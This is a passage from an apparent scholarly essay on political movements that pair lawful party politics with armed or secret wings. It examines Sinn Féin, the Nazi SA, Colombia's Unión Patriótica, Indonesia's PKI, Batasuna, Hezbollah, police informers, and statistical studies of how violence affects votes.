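Krings reports that Sinn Féin's share of the vote grew steadily on both sides of the border in the decade after the 1994 ceasefire. In 2001 the party passed the SDLP for the first time in a British general election, with 22 per cent of the Northern Ireland vote, and in 2005 it took 24 per cent. In the Republic it won a Dáil seat in 1997, its first in forty years, and had five by 2006. Haverty's *The armalite and the ballot box* reports that the party won the most first-preference votes in the 2020 Irish general election, topping the poll in 24 of 39 constituencies. The Economist's *United, across the border* calls Sinn Féin the largest and wealthiest party on the island.

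Most of Sinn Féin's electoral growth came after the IRA had stopped fighting, which suggests that the armed campaign had been holding the party back. Alternatively, the campaign may have made Sinn Féin important enough to negotiate with, and voters may then have rewarded it for ending a war that a purely political party could not have ended. The election results fit both accounts, and by 2020 many of the party's voters were too young to remember the violence.

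### How lawful politics can moderate a movement

Political scientists have a general theory of such changes, the inclusion–moderation hypothesis, which holds that groups may become more moderate when a political system lets them compete openly. *Can Islamists Become Moderates?* (Schwedler 2011) traces the hypothesis partly to studies of socialist and Catholic parties in Europe, which entered elections hoping for quick gains and ended up compromising on their original aims.

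Elections can displace an armed campaign in several ways. A party whose supporters are a minority must appeal to other people, who may dislike its methods. It acquires organisers and candidates whose careers depend on votes. Its potential allies set conditions, and it has offices and public figures that the state can easily watch or punish. Sinn Féin faced most of these pressures between 1982 and 1994.

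Scholars disagree about whether a group counts as moderate once it obeys the rules or only once its beliefs change. Schwedler warns that a group may stand in elections for purely strategic reasons and keep a radical agenda. In Schwedler's comparison of two Islamist parties in the 1990s, the Jordanian party became more tolerant of other views and the Yemeni party did not. The Jordanian party had seriously debated whether its principles allowed it to take part, and had held its members to the result. Shelef and Shelef, in *Democratic Inclusion and Religious Nationalists in Israel*, list radical religious parties in Greece, Poland and Bosnia that took part in elections without moderating in substance.

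Sinn Féin changed its behaviour far more than its beliefs. It still wanted a united Ireland and still said that the armed struggle had been legitimate. The political scientist Matthew Whiting (2016), in *New routes to old goals*, argues that republicans gave up violence because Britain let them pursue the same aim lawfully. Britain treated Irish unity as a legitimate goal and, though it passed harsh laws against the IRA, did not try to suppress Sinn Féin. Spain, Turkey and Israel have banned parties in comparable conflicts.

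Whiting's earlier and longer study, *Defying Moderation?* (2013), adds other conditions. The institutions must be stable enough for a party to expect to compete again, and the risks of joining must be fairly low. Republicans also wanted outside guarantees, which they found in the United States, and their leaders had enough freedom from the rank and file to change course.

### Why inclusion did not moderate the Nazis

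The Nazi Party also entered elections after failing to take power by force. The German authorities also tolerated it most of the time, and its leaders did give up on a putsch. The party ended parliamentary government within two months of taking office, though until then an observer who judged moderation by conduct alone might have counted it as a partial success for the theory.

Several of the conditions were missing in Germany. Its institutions were failing by 1930, when chancellors began to govern by presidential decree, so the Nazis had little reason to plan for decades of ordinary electoral competition. Voters also didn't punish the party for violence as they had in Northern Ireland, where Sinn Féin was stuck at about a tenth of the vote while the IRA fought. The Nazis became the largest party in Germany with the SA active in the streets. When they needed allies, Papen and his circle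 did not make them disband the SA first. Papen's circle risked the state on the belief that a cabinet full of conservatives would restrain Hitler, a version of the inclusion–moderation argument.

The difference in the two movements' aims probably mattered more. Neither gave up its main goal, but Sinn Féin could in principle achieve a united Ireland by winning votes and then go on standing in elections. The Nazis wanted a state in which nobody could vote them out. Elections restrain a party with that aim only until it wins power. Whiting acknowledges this danger, noting that a party may seek a democratic mandate in order to dismantle democracy for good.

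This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. Scholars worked out many of its conditions from cases whose outcomes they already knew, and a condition like "stable institutions" is easier to recognise afterwards. In 1932 Papen could have cited a working civil service, a loyal army and a president with the power to dismiss the chancellor as evidence that Germany's institutions were stable.

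How much power a party will get on entering office is easier to judge in advance. Whiting compares Sinn Féin with Fianna Fáil, the party formed by republicans who had lost the Irish Civil War in 1923. Fianna Fáil entered the Dáil in 1927 and came to power in 1932. The system concentrated power in the government, so Fianna Fáil could remove most of the British elements from the constitution, though it kept holding elections. Northern Ireland's power-sharing rules gave Sinn Féin much less freedom, since unionists could veto major changes. Sinn Féin did not get a share of control over the police until 2010, five years after the IRA disarmed. By contrast, the Nazis got control of the Prussian police in 1933, while the SA was still at full strength.

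## How one track damages the other: reprisals, bans, informers and splits

The Nazis, the Bolsheviks and Sinn Féin all reached government. Other movements that combined lawful politics with force or secret work lost their party, their leaders or nearly all their members because one track damaged the other. Their histories help to balance the famous successes, though cases of severe damage can show how it happens but not how often.

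Opponents sometimes attack people on one track in reprisal for something the other track has done, or that they believe it has done. A government can also ban the lawful track. A state informer inside the movement can use a post on one track to betray people on the other. The movement can also split, and members of one track can turn on the other without any help from the state.

### Reprisals against the Unión Patriótica

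Colombia's Unión Patriótica (UP), or Patriotic Union, grew out of peace talks between the government and the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), the country's largest guerrilla army. The two sides agreed to a truce in 1984, and the party was founded on 28 May 1985. Colombia's Communist Party, which was close to the guerrillas, had for years taught the "combination of all forms of struggle", a strategy of using legal and armed means at once. The FARC kept its weapons, and some guerrilla commanders stood as UP candidates. But the UP also attracted trade unionists and local activists who had never carried a gun.

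In 1986 the UP won seats in Congress, and its presidential candidate, Jaime Pardo Leal, came third with about 4.5 per cent of the vote. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Colombia Is Responsible for the Elimination of the Patriotic Union Political Party* (2023), paramilitary groups then allied with traditional politicians, business groups and parts of the armed forces to stop the party's rise. Gunmen murdered Pardo Leal in October 1987 and his successor, Bernardo Jaramillo, in March 1990, while Jaramillo was running for president.

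The Special Jurisdiction for Peace is a tribunal that Colombia created under its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC. It found that attacks on the party between 1984 and 2016 killed 4,616 people and that another 1,117 disappeared, 5,733 in all, as JEP Visible reports. Of these, 538 did not belong to the party. The Inter-American Court counted more than 6,000 victims in a ruling it announced in January 2023, but that total includes people who survived torture, attempted murder or expulsion from their homes. The court's official summary, *Caso Integrantes y Militantes de la Unión Patriótica vs. Colombia* (2022), lists 3,170 killings and 521 disappearances, 3,691 in all. The tribunal's count covers ten more years, but that can't explain much of the gap, since the tribunal found that the sustained violence ended in 2007. More likely, the two bodies accepted different lists of cases.

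Reuters' *Colombia court says 5,733 people killed, disappeared in campaign against left-wing party* (2022) reports that the tribunal linked the killings to paramilitaries with military backing. Before the Inter-American Court, Colombia accepted part of the responsibility but disputed some of the facts, the number of victims and some of the violations. The court held the state responsible for its agents' actions and for tolerating those of others, and called the campaign a crime against humanity.

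In December 2025 the peace tribunal went further, calling it genocide and charging five retired army commanders, according to *Camino al Andar* (2025), the newsletter of Corporación Reiniciar, an organisation that represents victims. The word is contentious because the United Nations genocide convention does not protect political groups, although Colombian law does. In November 2026 the tribunal charged eight former members of military intelligence units, whom it accuses of helping to watch party members and pass information to the groups that attacked them. Radio Santa Fe's *JEP imputa a ocho exintegrantes de inteligencia militar por presunto genocidio* (2026) notes that the accused are presumed innocent.

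Some writers also blame the FARC. The journalist Steven Dudley argues in *Walking Ghosts* (2004) that the guerrillas used the party to build up their own forces while its members took the risks. If so, the FARC was reckless with other people's lives, but the killers are no less guilty.

The link with the FARC clearly contributed to the killings, though it is hard to say how much. Officials publicly treated the party as an "internal enemy" and its members as guerrilla helpers. The timing suggests that the party's success also mattered. The tribunal found three peaks in the violence, and the first began in February 1988, a month before Colombians elected their mayors directly for the first time. The later peaks, in 1996–97 and 2001–02, came long after the truce had collapsed and Jaramillo had distanced the party from the guerrillas. By then the link was probably more a justification for the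 killings than a motive. Breaking with the FARC could not protect party members, because their killers decided who counted as a guerrilla.

The reprisals also fell on the party rather than on the guerrillas who had provoked them. Candidates were easier to reach because they held public meetings and usually had known addresses, while guerrillas could retreat into the mountains. The FARC grew during the 1990s as the UP, its former party, collapsed. In 2002 the electoral authority withdrew the UP's legal status because the party had won too few votes. The UP recovered its status in 2013, after Colombia's highest administrative court ruled that the authority should have considered how the extermination had affected the party's ability to compete.

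### Indonesia after 30 September 1965

In 1965 the Communist Party of Indonesia (PKI) claimed about three million members, more than any other Communist party outside the Soviet Union and China. It had won 16 per cent of the vote in the 1955 national election. The country had not held another since, and the party relied on President Sukarno, who protected it and gave its leaders posts in his government. The party had no guerrilla army, but it also worked covertly through a small unit called the Special Bureau, which cultivated sympathisers among army officers and reported to the party's chairman, D. N. Aidit.

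On the night of 30 September 1965, officers who called themselves the 30 September Movement sent soldiers to seize seven of the army's top generals. The soldiers killed six, and the seventh escaped. Major General Suharto crushed the Movement within about a day. On 2 October, even though the Movement had already failed, the party's newspaper printed an editorial supporting it.

The army blamed the whole party. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed perhaps half a million people, though estimates vary widely. The army imprisoned hundreds of thousands more, most without trial. Suharto banned the party in March 1966 and later replaced Sukarno as president.

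Historians still disagree about who planned the Movement. Suharto's government maintained for three decades that the party had planned it. Benedict Anderson and Ruth McVey, in a 1966 analysis written at Cornell University, treated the Movement as a quarrel within the army. In *Pretext for Mass Murder* (2006), John Roosa concludes that Aidit and the Special Bureau helped sympathetic officers organise the action, but that the party's ordinary members knew nothing about it. Roosa's account best explains why those members neither rose in support of the Movement nor went into hiding.

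Responsibility for the massacres is also disputed. Official accounts under Suharto described them as spontaneous revenge by an angry population. Jess Melvin, who obtained the army's records from the province of Aceh, argues in *The Army and the Indonesian Genocide* (2018) that the army ordered and coordinated the killing, and this evidence makes it very hard to believe that the massacres were spontaneous. Civilians still did much of the killing in some regions. The United States encouraged the army, and army officers received names of party members from an American embassy official.

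A movement can try to limit exposure by keeping its tracks apart, and the PKI kept its secret work well away from its other activities. This didn't help, because the army did not distinguish between Communists who had known about the plot and those who hadn't. The secrecy may even have made things worse, since it left three million people with no warning of an action they would be held responsible for. They also had almost no weapons. The party had called that year for the government to arm workers and peasants, which alarmed the generals, but few of its supporters had received any training.

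### The ban on Batasuna

Batasuna was the party of Basques who supported or excused Euskadi Ta Askatasuna (ETA), an armed group that began killing people in 1968 to win an independent Basque state. Spain let the party stand under several names for more than twenty years, and the party usually won 10 to 18 per cent of the vote in Basque regional elections.

In June 2002 the Spanish parliament passed a law that allowed the Supreme Court to dissolve a party for repeatedly supporting terrorism. The law did not forbid any political aim, and other parties that wanted Basque independence stayed legal. In March 2003 the court dissolved Batasuna and two related parties. It concluded that the armed group ETA had set them up and still directed them, and that their formal separation from it was a tactic. The evidence included people who had worked for both ETA and the parties, public honours for convicted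 ETA members, and a consistent refusal to condemn ETA's attacks.

Batasuna took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled unanimously for Spain in June 2009. Because a ban interferes with freedom of association, the judges asked whether it met a pressing social need. They considered whether there was good evidence of a sufficiently imminent danger to democracy, whether the acts and speeches in question were attributable to the party as a whole, and whether these added up to a model of society incompatible with democracy. They accepted the Spanish courts' finding of a link with ETA. They also held that refusing to condemn violence could amount to tacit support, given decades of terrorism that all the other parties had condemned. They noted, however, that Spain had not based the ban on silence alone. In their view, a state does not have to wait for a party to take power before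 acting against it.

The Prussian interior ministry had made a similar argument about the Nazis in August 1930, holding the whole party responsible for its leaders' threats, but the German cabinet put off a decision. Spain's government, by contrast, had a parliamentary majority and a new law, and it did not want to bargain with Batasuna.

Martin Scheinin, the United Nations' special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, warned in 2008 that the law behind the ban was worded broadly enough to catch peaceful parties whose aims resembled those of a terrorist group. Batasuna's voters also found ways round the ban for a time. In 2005 a little-known Communist party won nine seats in the Basque parliament with Batasuna's backing, but the courts later closed that party too.

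Batasuna's leaders eventually broke with ETA's violence because that was the only way they could return to elections. In 2011 they founded a new party, Sortu, whose statutes rejected violence, including ETA's. That May a coalition with their support took about a quarter of the vote in Basque local elections, and in October ETA announced a permanent end to its campaign. In 2024 the coalition's successor won as many seats in the Basque parliament as the largest nationalist party.

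The ban probably hastened this, but the police also contributed by arresting one ETA leadership after another, with growing help from France. Britain reached a similar result while leaving Sinn Féin legal. In both countries the movement could still pursue its aim by lawful means, so its leaders had something to gain by giving up the armed track.

Outlawing an armed group seems to achieve much less. In *Introducing the Proscription of Armed Actors Dataset*, Lundgren, Janson and Lundqvist (2024) collected 884 decisions by 18 governments and international bodies to list armed groups as terrorists, and compared them with monthly deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2020. Each additional listing was associated with 1.2 per cent fewer deaths, which could be due to chance. A listing by the European Union was associated with 5 per cent fewer. Among the sanctions attached to listings, only arms embargoes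 had a clear association with fewer deaths.

Many of these listings came from foreign governments, and none of this evidence measures the effect of banning a party at home. The weak results still make sense, because an armed group already operates outside the law and loses little from a new legal label. A party needs legal status to stand candidates, rent offices and hold a bank account, so it has far more to lose when a government uses the law against a movement that has both.

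### Informers on both tracks

Roman Malinovsky was a metalworker and trade union leader who became an agent of the Russian police in 1910. In January 1912 he joined the Bolsheviks' Central Committee, with Lenin's support. That autumn he won a seat in the Duma, the Russian parliament, after the police made sure that his criminal record did not block his candidacy. He soon led the Bolshevik deputies. The police paid him 500 roubles a month, and later more, and their director edited speeches that Lenin had helped to write.

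The post gave Malinovsky access to both the party's legal work and its underground work. As a deputy he could travel and meet organisers openly, and as a member of the Central Committee he knew which of them were living under false names. He betrayed dozens of people, including Stalin and Yakov Sverdlov, whom the police arrested in early 1913. In May 1914 a new deputy interior minister, who feared a scandal, made him resign and leave the country. Lenin defended him against rumours that he was an informer until the February Revolution of 1917 opened the police archives. The Bolsheviks shot him in 1918.

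Lenin later claimed that the party had still gained. In *"Left-Wing" Communism* (1920), he wrote that Malinovsky had sent scores of the best Bolsheviks to prison and death. But to keep the party's trust, Lenin argued, Malinovsky also had to help it set up legal newspapers, which educated tens of thousands of new Bolsheviks. Lenin thought the damage would have been greater without the right balance between legal and illegal work.

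Lenin had been badly wrong about Malinovsky and had every reason to play down the harm. The police also believed they were gaining. They wanted to keep Russia's Marxists divided, and Malinovsky helped to break up the joint group of Bolshevik and Menshevik deputies. Lenin wanted that split too. But he had a point about the harm, because a legal newspaper still prints the party's articles even if a spy helped to found it, while the police will know where to find a secret printing press he helped to set up. Informers do much more harm to secret work than to public work, and they are most dangerous when the same person takes part in both.

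Sealing off the secret work is not a reliable solution, because leaders then can't easily check on the people doing it. The Socialist Revolutionaries gave great independence to their Combat Organization, which carried out assassinations. That independence helped protect its chief, Yevno Azef, who worked for the police until a journalist exposed him in 1908.

Denis Donaldson had also worked on both tracks. He had been in the IRA and in prison with Bobby Sands, and he later ran Sinn Féin's office at Stormont, the seat of Northern Ireland's assembly. In October 2002 the police raided the office and arrested Donaldson and others on suspicion of running a republican spy ring inside the government. Britain suspended the power-sharing institutions within two weeks, and they did not return until 2007. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2005, saying it was no longer in the public interest. Days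 later Donaldson admitted that he had been a British agent for about twenty years. A gunman killed him in Donegal the following April, and the Real IRA later claimed responsibility.

Donaldson said there had never been a spy ring, while the police insisted there had. Unionists readily believed the accusation because the IRA still existed and still had most of its weapons. Sinn Féin lost its place in government because of the suspicion, at least for a time. The harm done by Donaldson's reports is less clear, since the party's vote grew both while he was spying on it and after he confessed.

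### The storm troopers against the party

The Nazi movement's most serious internal quarrel was partly about money. *Parliamentary representation and right-wing violence* (Haass, De Juan and colleagues, 2024) describes the party and the SA as two organisations with different members and increasingly different goals. Party members were mostly middle class, while the storm troopers were mostly working class. Many storm troopers had no job, and some lived in SA barracks. Local party officials collected the membership fees, including a special charge for the SA, but passed on little of the money, so the men had to buy their own uniforms. Control of this money was the party's main means of controlling the SA, but it also made the storm troopers resent the party.

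In 1930 some SA leaders also demanded high places on the party's list of Reichstag candidates, because a seat would have given them a salary and immunity from prosecution. Hitler refused, and ruled that nobody could hold both an SA command and a seat. At the end of August, two weeks before the election, men under Walter Stennes, the SA commander for Berlin and eastern Germany, stormed the party's Berlin headquarters. Hitler hurried to the city, promised the SA more money and made himself its supreme commander.

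The truce lasted seven months. In March 1931 the government issued an emergency decree that tightened police control over political meetings, and Hitler ordered the SA to obey it. Stennes thought the legal course was getting nowhere. When Hitler dismissed him, his men occupied the party's Berlin offices and its newspaper, and the party needed the city's police to remove them. Most storm troopers stayed loyal to Hitler, and the revolt soon collapsed.

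Success at the polls did not calm the SA. Haass and colleagues compared the home towns of Nazi candidates who narrowly won a Reichstag seat in July 1932 with those of candidates who narrowly missed one. Their initial results show more street violence afterwards in the winners' home towns. In areas with many elected candidates, SA units had gained members, but their leaders also reported more discontent about the party's prospects. The likely reason is that the party still had no share in government despite winning seats.

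After January 1933 the party no longer needed the SA as leverage, but Ernst Röhm, the SA's chief of staff, wanted his men, now numbering millions, to become the core of a new army. The generals would not accept this, and Hitler needed their support more than Röhm's, particularly with Hindenburg close to death. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, the SS and the police, with help from the army, murdered Röhm and at least 80 other people. Some victims, including the former chancellor Schleicher, had nothing to do with the SA. Hitler had only been able to expel rebels in 1931, but he now controlled a state that could kill them. The cabinet then passed a law declaring the killings legal.

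### Why control leaves evidence

Leaders can prevent some of this trouble by supervising their armed men more closely, but in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) the political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains why this is dangerous. Subordinates in a violent organisation often have different aims from their leaders. Some want more violence, and others want to keep the money. To use force for a political purpose, leaders have to choose the targets, pay the right people and check what they did. This takes orders, reports, accounts and meetings, all of which can lead the police to the organisation. Leaders who put secrecy first must give their subordinates more freedom, and accept more theft and more attacks that hurt the organisation politically.

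Shapiro finds this trade-off in groups as different as Russian revolutionaries before 1917 and al-Qaeda, whose managers sometimes demanded that men in hiding account for small expenses. Much of his evidence comes from documents that governments captured, so it may over-represent groups that kept records. But the same logic applies to groups without written records, because a courier or a meeting can give a group away as easily as a ledger can.

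The dilemma is probably worse for a movement that also has a legal party. Control matters more because a badly chosen bombing can lose the movement votes and allies, as the IRA's attack at Enniskillen did. Captured accounts are also more damaging. They may lead to arrests in an ordinary guerrilla group, but if they show that a party's leaders gave the orders, a court may have grounds to dissolve the party. Spain's judges relied on signs of this kind against Batasuna.

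Loose control is no safer. In July 1917 Bolshevik leaders went to prison or into hiding for a rising that most of them had opposed. Leaders can try to avoid both dangers by relying on a few old friends who need no written orders. But that limits how large the armed track can grow, and any informer among the friends does much more harm.

### Hezbollah beside a weak state

Evidence that a party has an armed wing endangers the party only if somebody can act on it. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Shia movement in Lebanon, never hid that it had both a party and an army. It was the only faction to keep its weapons after the civil war of 1975–90, according to Ya Libnan's *Protesters gather across Lebanon in 'day of rage'* (2026). It entered parliament in 1992 and the cabinet in 2005. In 2008 the armed track protected the lawful one and improved its position. When the government tried to ban Hezbollah's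 military communications network, Hezbollah's fighters took over much of west Beirut within days, and the settlement that followed gave the movement and its allies enough cabinet seats to block major decisions.

By December 2026 that protection had become much weaker. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and many of its commanders in the war that ended with a ceasefire in November 2024. In March 2026, after another war with Israel broke out, the Lebanese government declared the group's military activities illegal. In June, Israel and Lebanon agreed to tie Israel's phased withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. By August the two governments had a shortlist of countries that might send troops to verify the disarmament, according to *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026).

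In November the authorities seized a truck carrying explosives at a checkpoint in Dahr al-Baidar. Hezbollah acknowledged owning the truck and said the explosives were for use against Israeli forces in southern Lebanon. On 1 December the cabinet sent the case to the Judicial Council, a national security court whose decisions are final. Hezbollah's two ministers walked out of the meeting and its supporters blocked roads around Beirut, according to Naharnet's *Cabinet refers Dahr al-Baidar case to Judicial Council* (2026). Two nights later some supporters paraded with assault rifles on the airport road, where a grenade and gunfire wounded three soldiers (Naharnet's *Army takes security measures ahead of Hezbollah's 'Day of Anger'* (2026)).

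The prime minister, Nawaf Salam, rejected Hezbollah's demand that he reverse the March decision, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters' Insult to Taif Agreement 'High Treason'* (2026) reports. Ministers from Amal, the other main Shia party and Hezbollah's closest ally, opposed the cabinet's decision but stayed in the meeting. Amal's leader, the parliament speaker Nabih Berri, did not call his supporters onto the streets. "We will not leave the government," he said, according to Naharnet's *Berri rejects street escalation, vows Amal ministers will not quit* (2026).

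The government may still be unable to enforce its decisions. *Lebanon's Hezbollah Showdown Moves From the Cabinet to the Street* (Cruise, 2026) puts the army at fewer than 80,000 people, earning about 30 per cent of their pre-2019 pay. The army has so far avoided a direct confrontation, and analysts disagree about whether it would obey an order to start one. *Disarming Hezbollah Can Only Succeed as a Domestic Process* (Safieddine, 2026) argues that military means alone are unlikely to work. In early December Hezbollah therefore still had both tracks. But the weapons that had won it a veto in 2008 were now leading to court cases and losing it the support of its main ally.

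### Proof, will and capacity

Exposure generally leads to punishment only if an opponent has some proof of a link between the tracks and both the will and the capacity to act on it. Which of these was missing varies a good deal from case to case.

| Case | Proof of a link | Will to punish | Capacity to punish | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Party, 1930–31 | Substantial | Weak in the national cabinet | Uncertain | No ban |
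| Bolsheviks, July 1917 | Substantial | Strong, but brief | Weak | Arrests, then recovery |
| PKI, 1965–66 | Almost none against ordinary members | Strong in the army | Overwhelming | Party destroyed |
| Unión Patriótica, from 1985 | Open at first, weaker later | Strong among its enemies | Strong against the party, weak against the FARC | Party nearly destroyed |
| Batasuna, 2003 | Accepted by two courts | Strong | Strong | Ban |
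| Hezbollah, 2008 | Open | Present | Lacking | Government backed down |
| Hezbollah, December 2026 | Open | Strong in most of the cabinet | Doubtful | Undecided |

Proof mattered less than one might expect. Indonesia's army destroyed a party with almost no evidence against its ordinary members, while German officials had two memoranda, and later the Boxheim documents, but never banned the Nazi Party. Proof matters most to a government that lets courts overrule it. A movement facing such a government can protect itself by leaving little evidence. It gains little from being careful against an opponent who wants only a pretext, because suspicion of a secret arm is enough.

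The will to act against a movement depended largely on whether powerful people had a use for it. Brüning wanted to keep negotiating with Hitler, and the German generals wanted the SA's men as reserves. Nobody with power in Madrid needed Batasuna. A movement that is useful to part of the establishment can therefore survive much evidence against it, but only until that part changes its mind or loses power. The PKI had relied on Sukarno in this way.

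The ability to strike at a movement varies by track as well as by state. An armed track deters reprisals only where it can protect the people on the lawful one. Colombia's army could not defeat the FARC, but enemies of the FARC's party could easily find its councillors. Hezbollah's politicians were much safer in 2008 because its fighters were in the same city and could take control of the streets within hours.

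All this is easier to judge afterwards, and governments often misjudge their own capacity. In 1932 the Prussian police enforced the ban on the SA without a fight, months after their minister had doubted they could.

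## What statistical studies find about violence and votes

The histories so far can't show how violence affects elections. The Nazi vote held steady during the ban on the SA, and Sinn Féin grew most after the IRA had stopped fighting, but many other things were changing in Germany and Ireland at the same time. Political scientists and economists have tried to isolate the effect of violence by comparing large numbers of towns, years or campaigns, some with violence and some without.

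Statistical studies examine both whether violence changes a party's share of the vote and whether electoral success changes how much violence the party's supporters commit. These two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a party does well in the towns where its militia fights. The fighting may have won votes, the votes may have brought the militia recruits, or people in those towns may have been angry enough both to fight and to vote for the party. A simple correlation is compatible with all three explanations, so a study's reliability depends on the comparison it uses to separate them.

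### Fascist violence and the Italian vote

Italy's Socialists won 32.3 per cent of the vote in November 1919, nearly double their share in 1913. A wave of strikes and factory occupations followed. Fascist squads burned down workers' clubs, beat Socialist representatives and killed activists, and the authorities mostly did not interfere. At the next election, in May 1921, the Socialists' share fell to 24.7 per cent and the Fascists made large gains.

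To find out whether the violence had contributed, Viganò, Della Sala and colleagues compared more than 5,000 municipalities in *Political violence & anti-system voting in interwar Italy* (2025). They searched two newspapers, one liberal and one Socialist, and found fascist violence in 111 places and socialist violence in 169, often in the same clashes. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how much a party's vote share changed between 1919 and 1921 in places with and without violence, and treated the gap between the two changes as the effect of the violence. A town that had always leaned to the right doesn't distort the result, because only changes count. But the method works only if both groups of places would have changed in the same way without the violence.

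They also ran a stricter version that matched violent places with peaceful ones resembling them. The results, in percentage points of the vote, were:

| Violence in the municipality | Comparison | Fascist vote | Socialist vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fascist, with or without socialist | All municipalities | +7.3 | −12.2 |
| Fascist, with or without socialist | Matched | nearly +5 | almost −11 |
| Socialist, with or without fascist | All municipalities | +5.5 | −9.6 |
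| Socialist, with or without fascist | Matched | +3.4 | −5.1 |
| Socialist only | All municipalities | +4.0 | −8.1 |
| Fascist only (14 places) | All municipalities | +7.1, uncertain | −12.7, uncertain |

The smaller figures are probably more accurate. Viganò and colleagues call their main estimates upper bounds, and controlling for local conditions, such as the number of industrial workers, cut them by up to 40 per cent.

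The Fascist figures are also less reliable than the Socialist ones. In 1921 the Fascists ran in a joint bloc with liberals and nationalists, so their votes were not counted separately. The Fascist share is instead inferred from the proportion of the bloc's elected candidates who were Fascists. A Fascist newspaper supplied that proportion for almost half of the municipalities, and the economists who compiled the data estimated it for the rest. The Socialist vote passed a check that it had been moving in the same way in both groups of places before the violence. Fascist support could not be checked this way because the party did not exist in 1913.

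The Socialist loss is therefore the firmer finding, but it could have come from fear as much as from persuasion. Turnout figures for single municipalities are missing, but turnout generally rose in the larger electoral districts. The Socialists also kept more of their support in their industrial strongholds than elsewhere, so it is unlikely that terror simply kept their core voters at home. It could still have driven out their organisers or made some people switch sides for safety.

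A movement deciding whether to keep a militia needs to know whose violence changed the vote. The study offers little evidence on this, because only 14 municipalities saw fascist violence without socialist violence. Where only the socialists were violent, the Fascists still gained about four points. Viganò and colleagues attribute this to how nationalists presented themselves. In their account, many voters feared a revolution like Russia's, blamed the left for starting the trouble and saw the Fascists as most willing to stop it. If so, a nationalist party benefits from violence whoever commits it, and the Fascists would have gained some votes even without squads. The squads may, however, have helped provoke the socialist violence.

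### Weimar Germany and the Hamburg marches

Two members of the same group, Bormann and Vigano, have since studied Germany. Their *Political Violence and Anti-System Voting in Interwar Germany* follows municipalities through all nine parliamentary elections from 1919 to 1933. A 2025 conference summary gives the direction of their results but not the size. Where either the far right or the far left had been violent, extreme nationalist parties gained votes and the Communists lost them. Witten/Herdecke University's *How political violence strengthened Hitler and Mussolini*, an overview of the group's research, reports similar patterns in Austria and Czechoslovakia.

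This can be reconciled with the election results of spring 1932, which gave no sign that the Nazis needed uniformed men on the streets. A two-month ban could not make voters forget years of street fighting, and if communist violence also helped the Nazis, they could keep benefiting from it while their own men were off the streets.

*Going Viral* (Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues, 2025) studies marches, a milder use of the streets than violence. On 17 and 20 April 1932, days after the national government banned the SA, the Nazis held two large marches through Hamburg. About 13,000 people took part, most of them party members. The study took the routes from police records and used the city's address book to identify the households near them. It then compared changes in the vote in 622 precincts over six elections. One was in 1930, included to check earlier trends, two more came before the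 marches, and three came after.

On average, precincts along the march routes swung to the Nazis by one or two percentage points more than the least exposed precincts, and the difference lasted into 1933. The marches raised the Nazi vote in precincts where the party already had roughly 29 per cent or more. These precincts tended to have many shopkeepers and white-collar workers. In more working-class precincts, where the party was weaker, the marches seem to have lowered its vote.

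The effect also spread to neighbourhoods that the marchers never entered. Caprettini and colleagues used deaths from the 1918 influenza epidemic to estimate which parts of the city mixed with each other. Where deaths in two neighbourhoods had risen and fallen together, people from the two had probably been meeting. Neighbourhoods linked in this way to the marching routes also moved towards the Nazis, and this indirect influence accounted for up to half of the total effect.

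Nazi support in Hamburg rose by five to six points after the marches, so the marches explain only a modest part of the party's support there. They are still good evidence that a show of strength can win over some voters and repel others, and that the balance depends on where it happens. A party that looked only at its overall gain would miss the places where its marches lost it votes.

### When violence costs a party votes

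Outside interwar Europe the results are more mixed, and they often depend on who the victims are. The political scientists Luis de la Calle and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca found that the Basque party Batasuna lost support when ETA killed members of the security forces or politicians who were not Basque nationalists, and gained support when it killed informers and drug dealers (summarised in McGrath and Gill, 2014, *An Exploratory Study on the Impact of Electoral Participation*). ETA's supporters apparently approved of some killings and not others, so a count of attacks alone would leave out much of what mattered to them.

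Location also mattered in Peru. From 1980, the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path fought the state, while other parties from the same Communist tradition stood for election in the United Left alliance. *Voting in the Shadow of Violence* (Birnir and Gohdes, 2018) compared provinces in the 1990 presidential election. The radical left did worse in provinces with extensive guerrilla violence and better in those further from it. Voters punished the governing party everywhere, and its share of the vote fell from 53.1 per cent in 1985 to 22.5 per cent, though an economic crisis also contributed.

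Birnir and Gohdes suggest that insurgents may accept such local losses because the government loses votes across the whole country. This is plausible for a movement that wants votes, but it fits Shining Path badly, since the guerrillas were trying to disrupt the elections. The government nevertheless arrested hundreds of United Left members on suspicion of links with them. This was not a multi-track strategy by the definition used here, and the left parties suffered for an armed campaign they did not control.

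Present-day Germany is another case in which violence and campaigning lack common direction, since right-wing attackers there usually act independently of the main far-right party, the Alternative for Germany (AfD). *Terrorism and Voting: The Rise of Right-Wing Populism in Germany* (2023), a working paper, compares towns where right-wing terrorist attacks succeeded with towns where they failed. Whether a bomb goes off is partly luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be similar. In state elections, the AfD gained more votes in the towns where attacks had succeeded, mainly through higher turnout. However, the political scientist Felix Haass (2025) reports that among 98 fatal right-wing attacks between 1990 and 2020, only the most intense attacks on minorities, which provoked a strong media reaction, reduced support for the far right.

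The evidence is too thin to conclude that violence always helps the nationalist right and always harms the left. The German results are mixed, and Viganò and colleagues concede that in Italy they can't tell whether nationalism or right-wing politics made the difference. They name ETA, which was nationalist and left-wing, as the kind of group that could help separate the two.

### Seats and street fighting in 1932

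The second question is whether winning elections makes a movement's armed men less violent. Sinn Féin's history suggests that it can over time, but the comparison of Nazi candidates' home towns mentioned earlier suggests the opposite effect, at least for a few weeks.

In the Reichstag election of July 1932, each party put forward a ranked list of candidates in each district and won roughly one seat for every 60,000 votes. In the district of Düsseldorf-Ost, the Nazis' 399,749 votes gave them six seats, so the first six candidates on their list were elected and the seventh was not. Nobody could know in advance exactly where the cutoff would fall, so the home towns of candidates who narrowly won a seat should resemble those of candidates who narrowly missed one. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups of towns. If violence differed between them after the election, winning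 the seat probably caused the difference.

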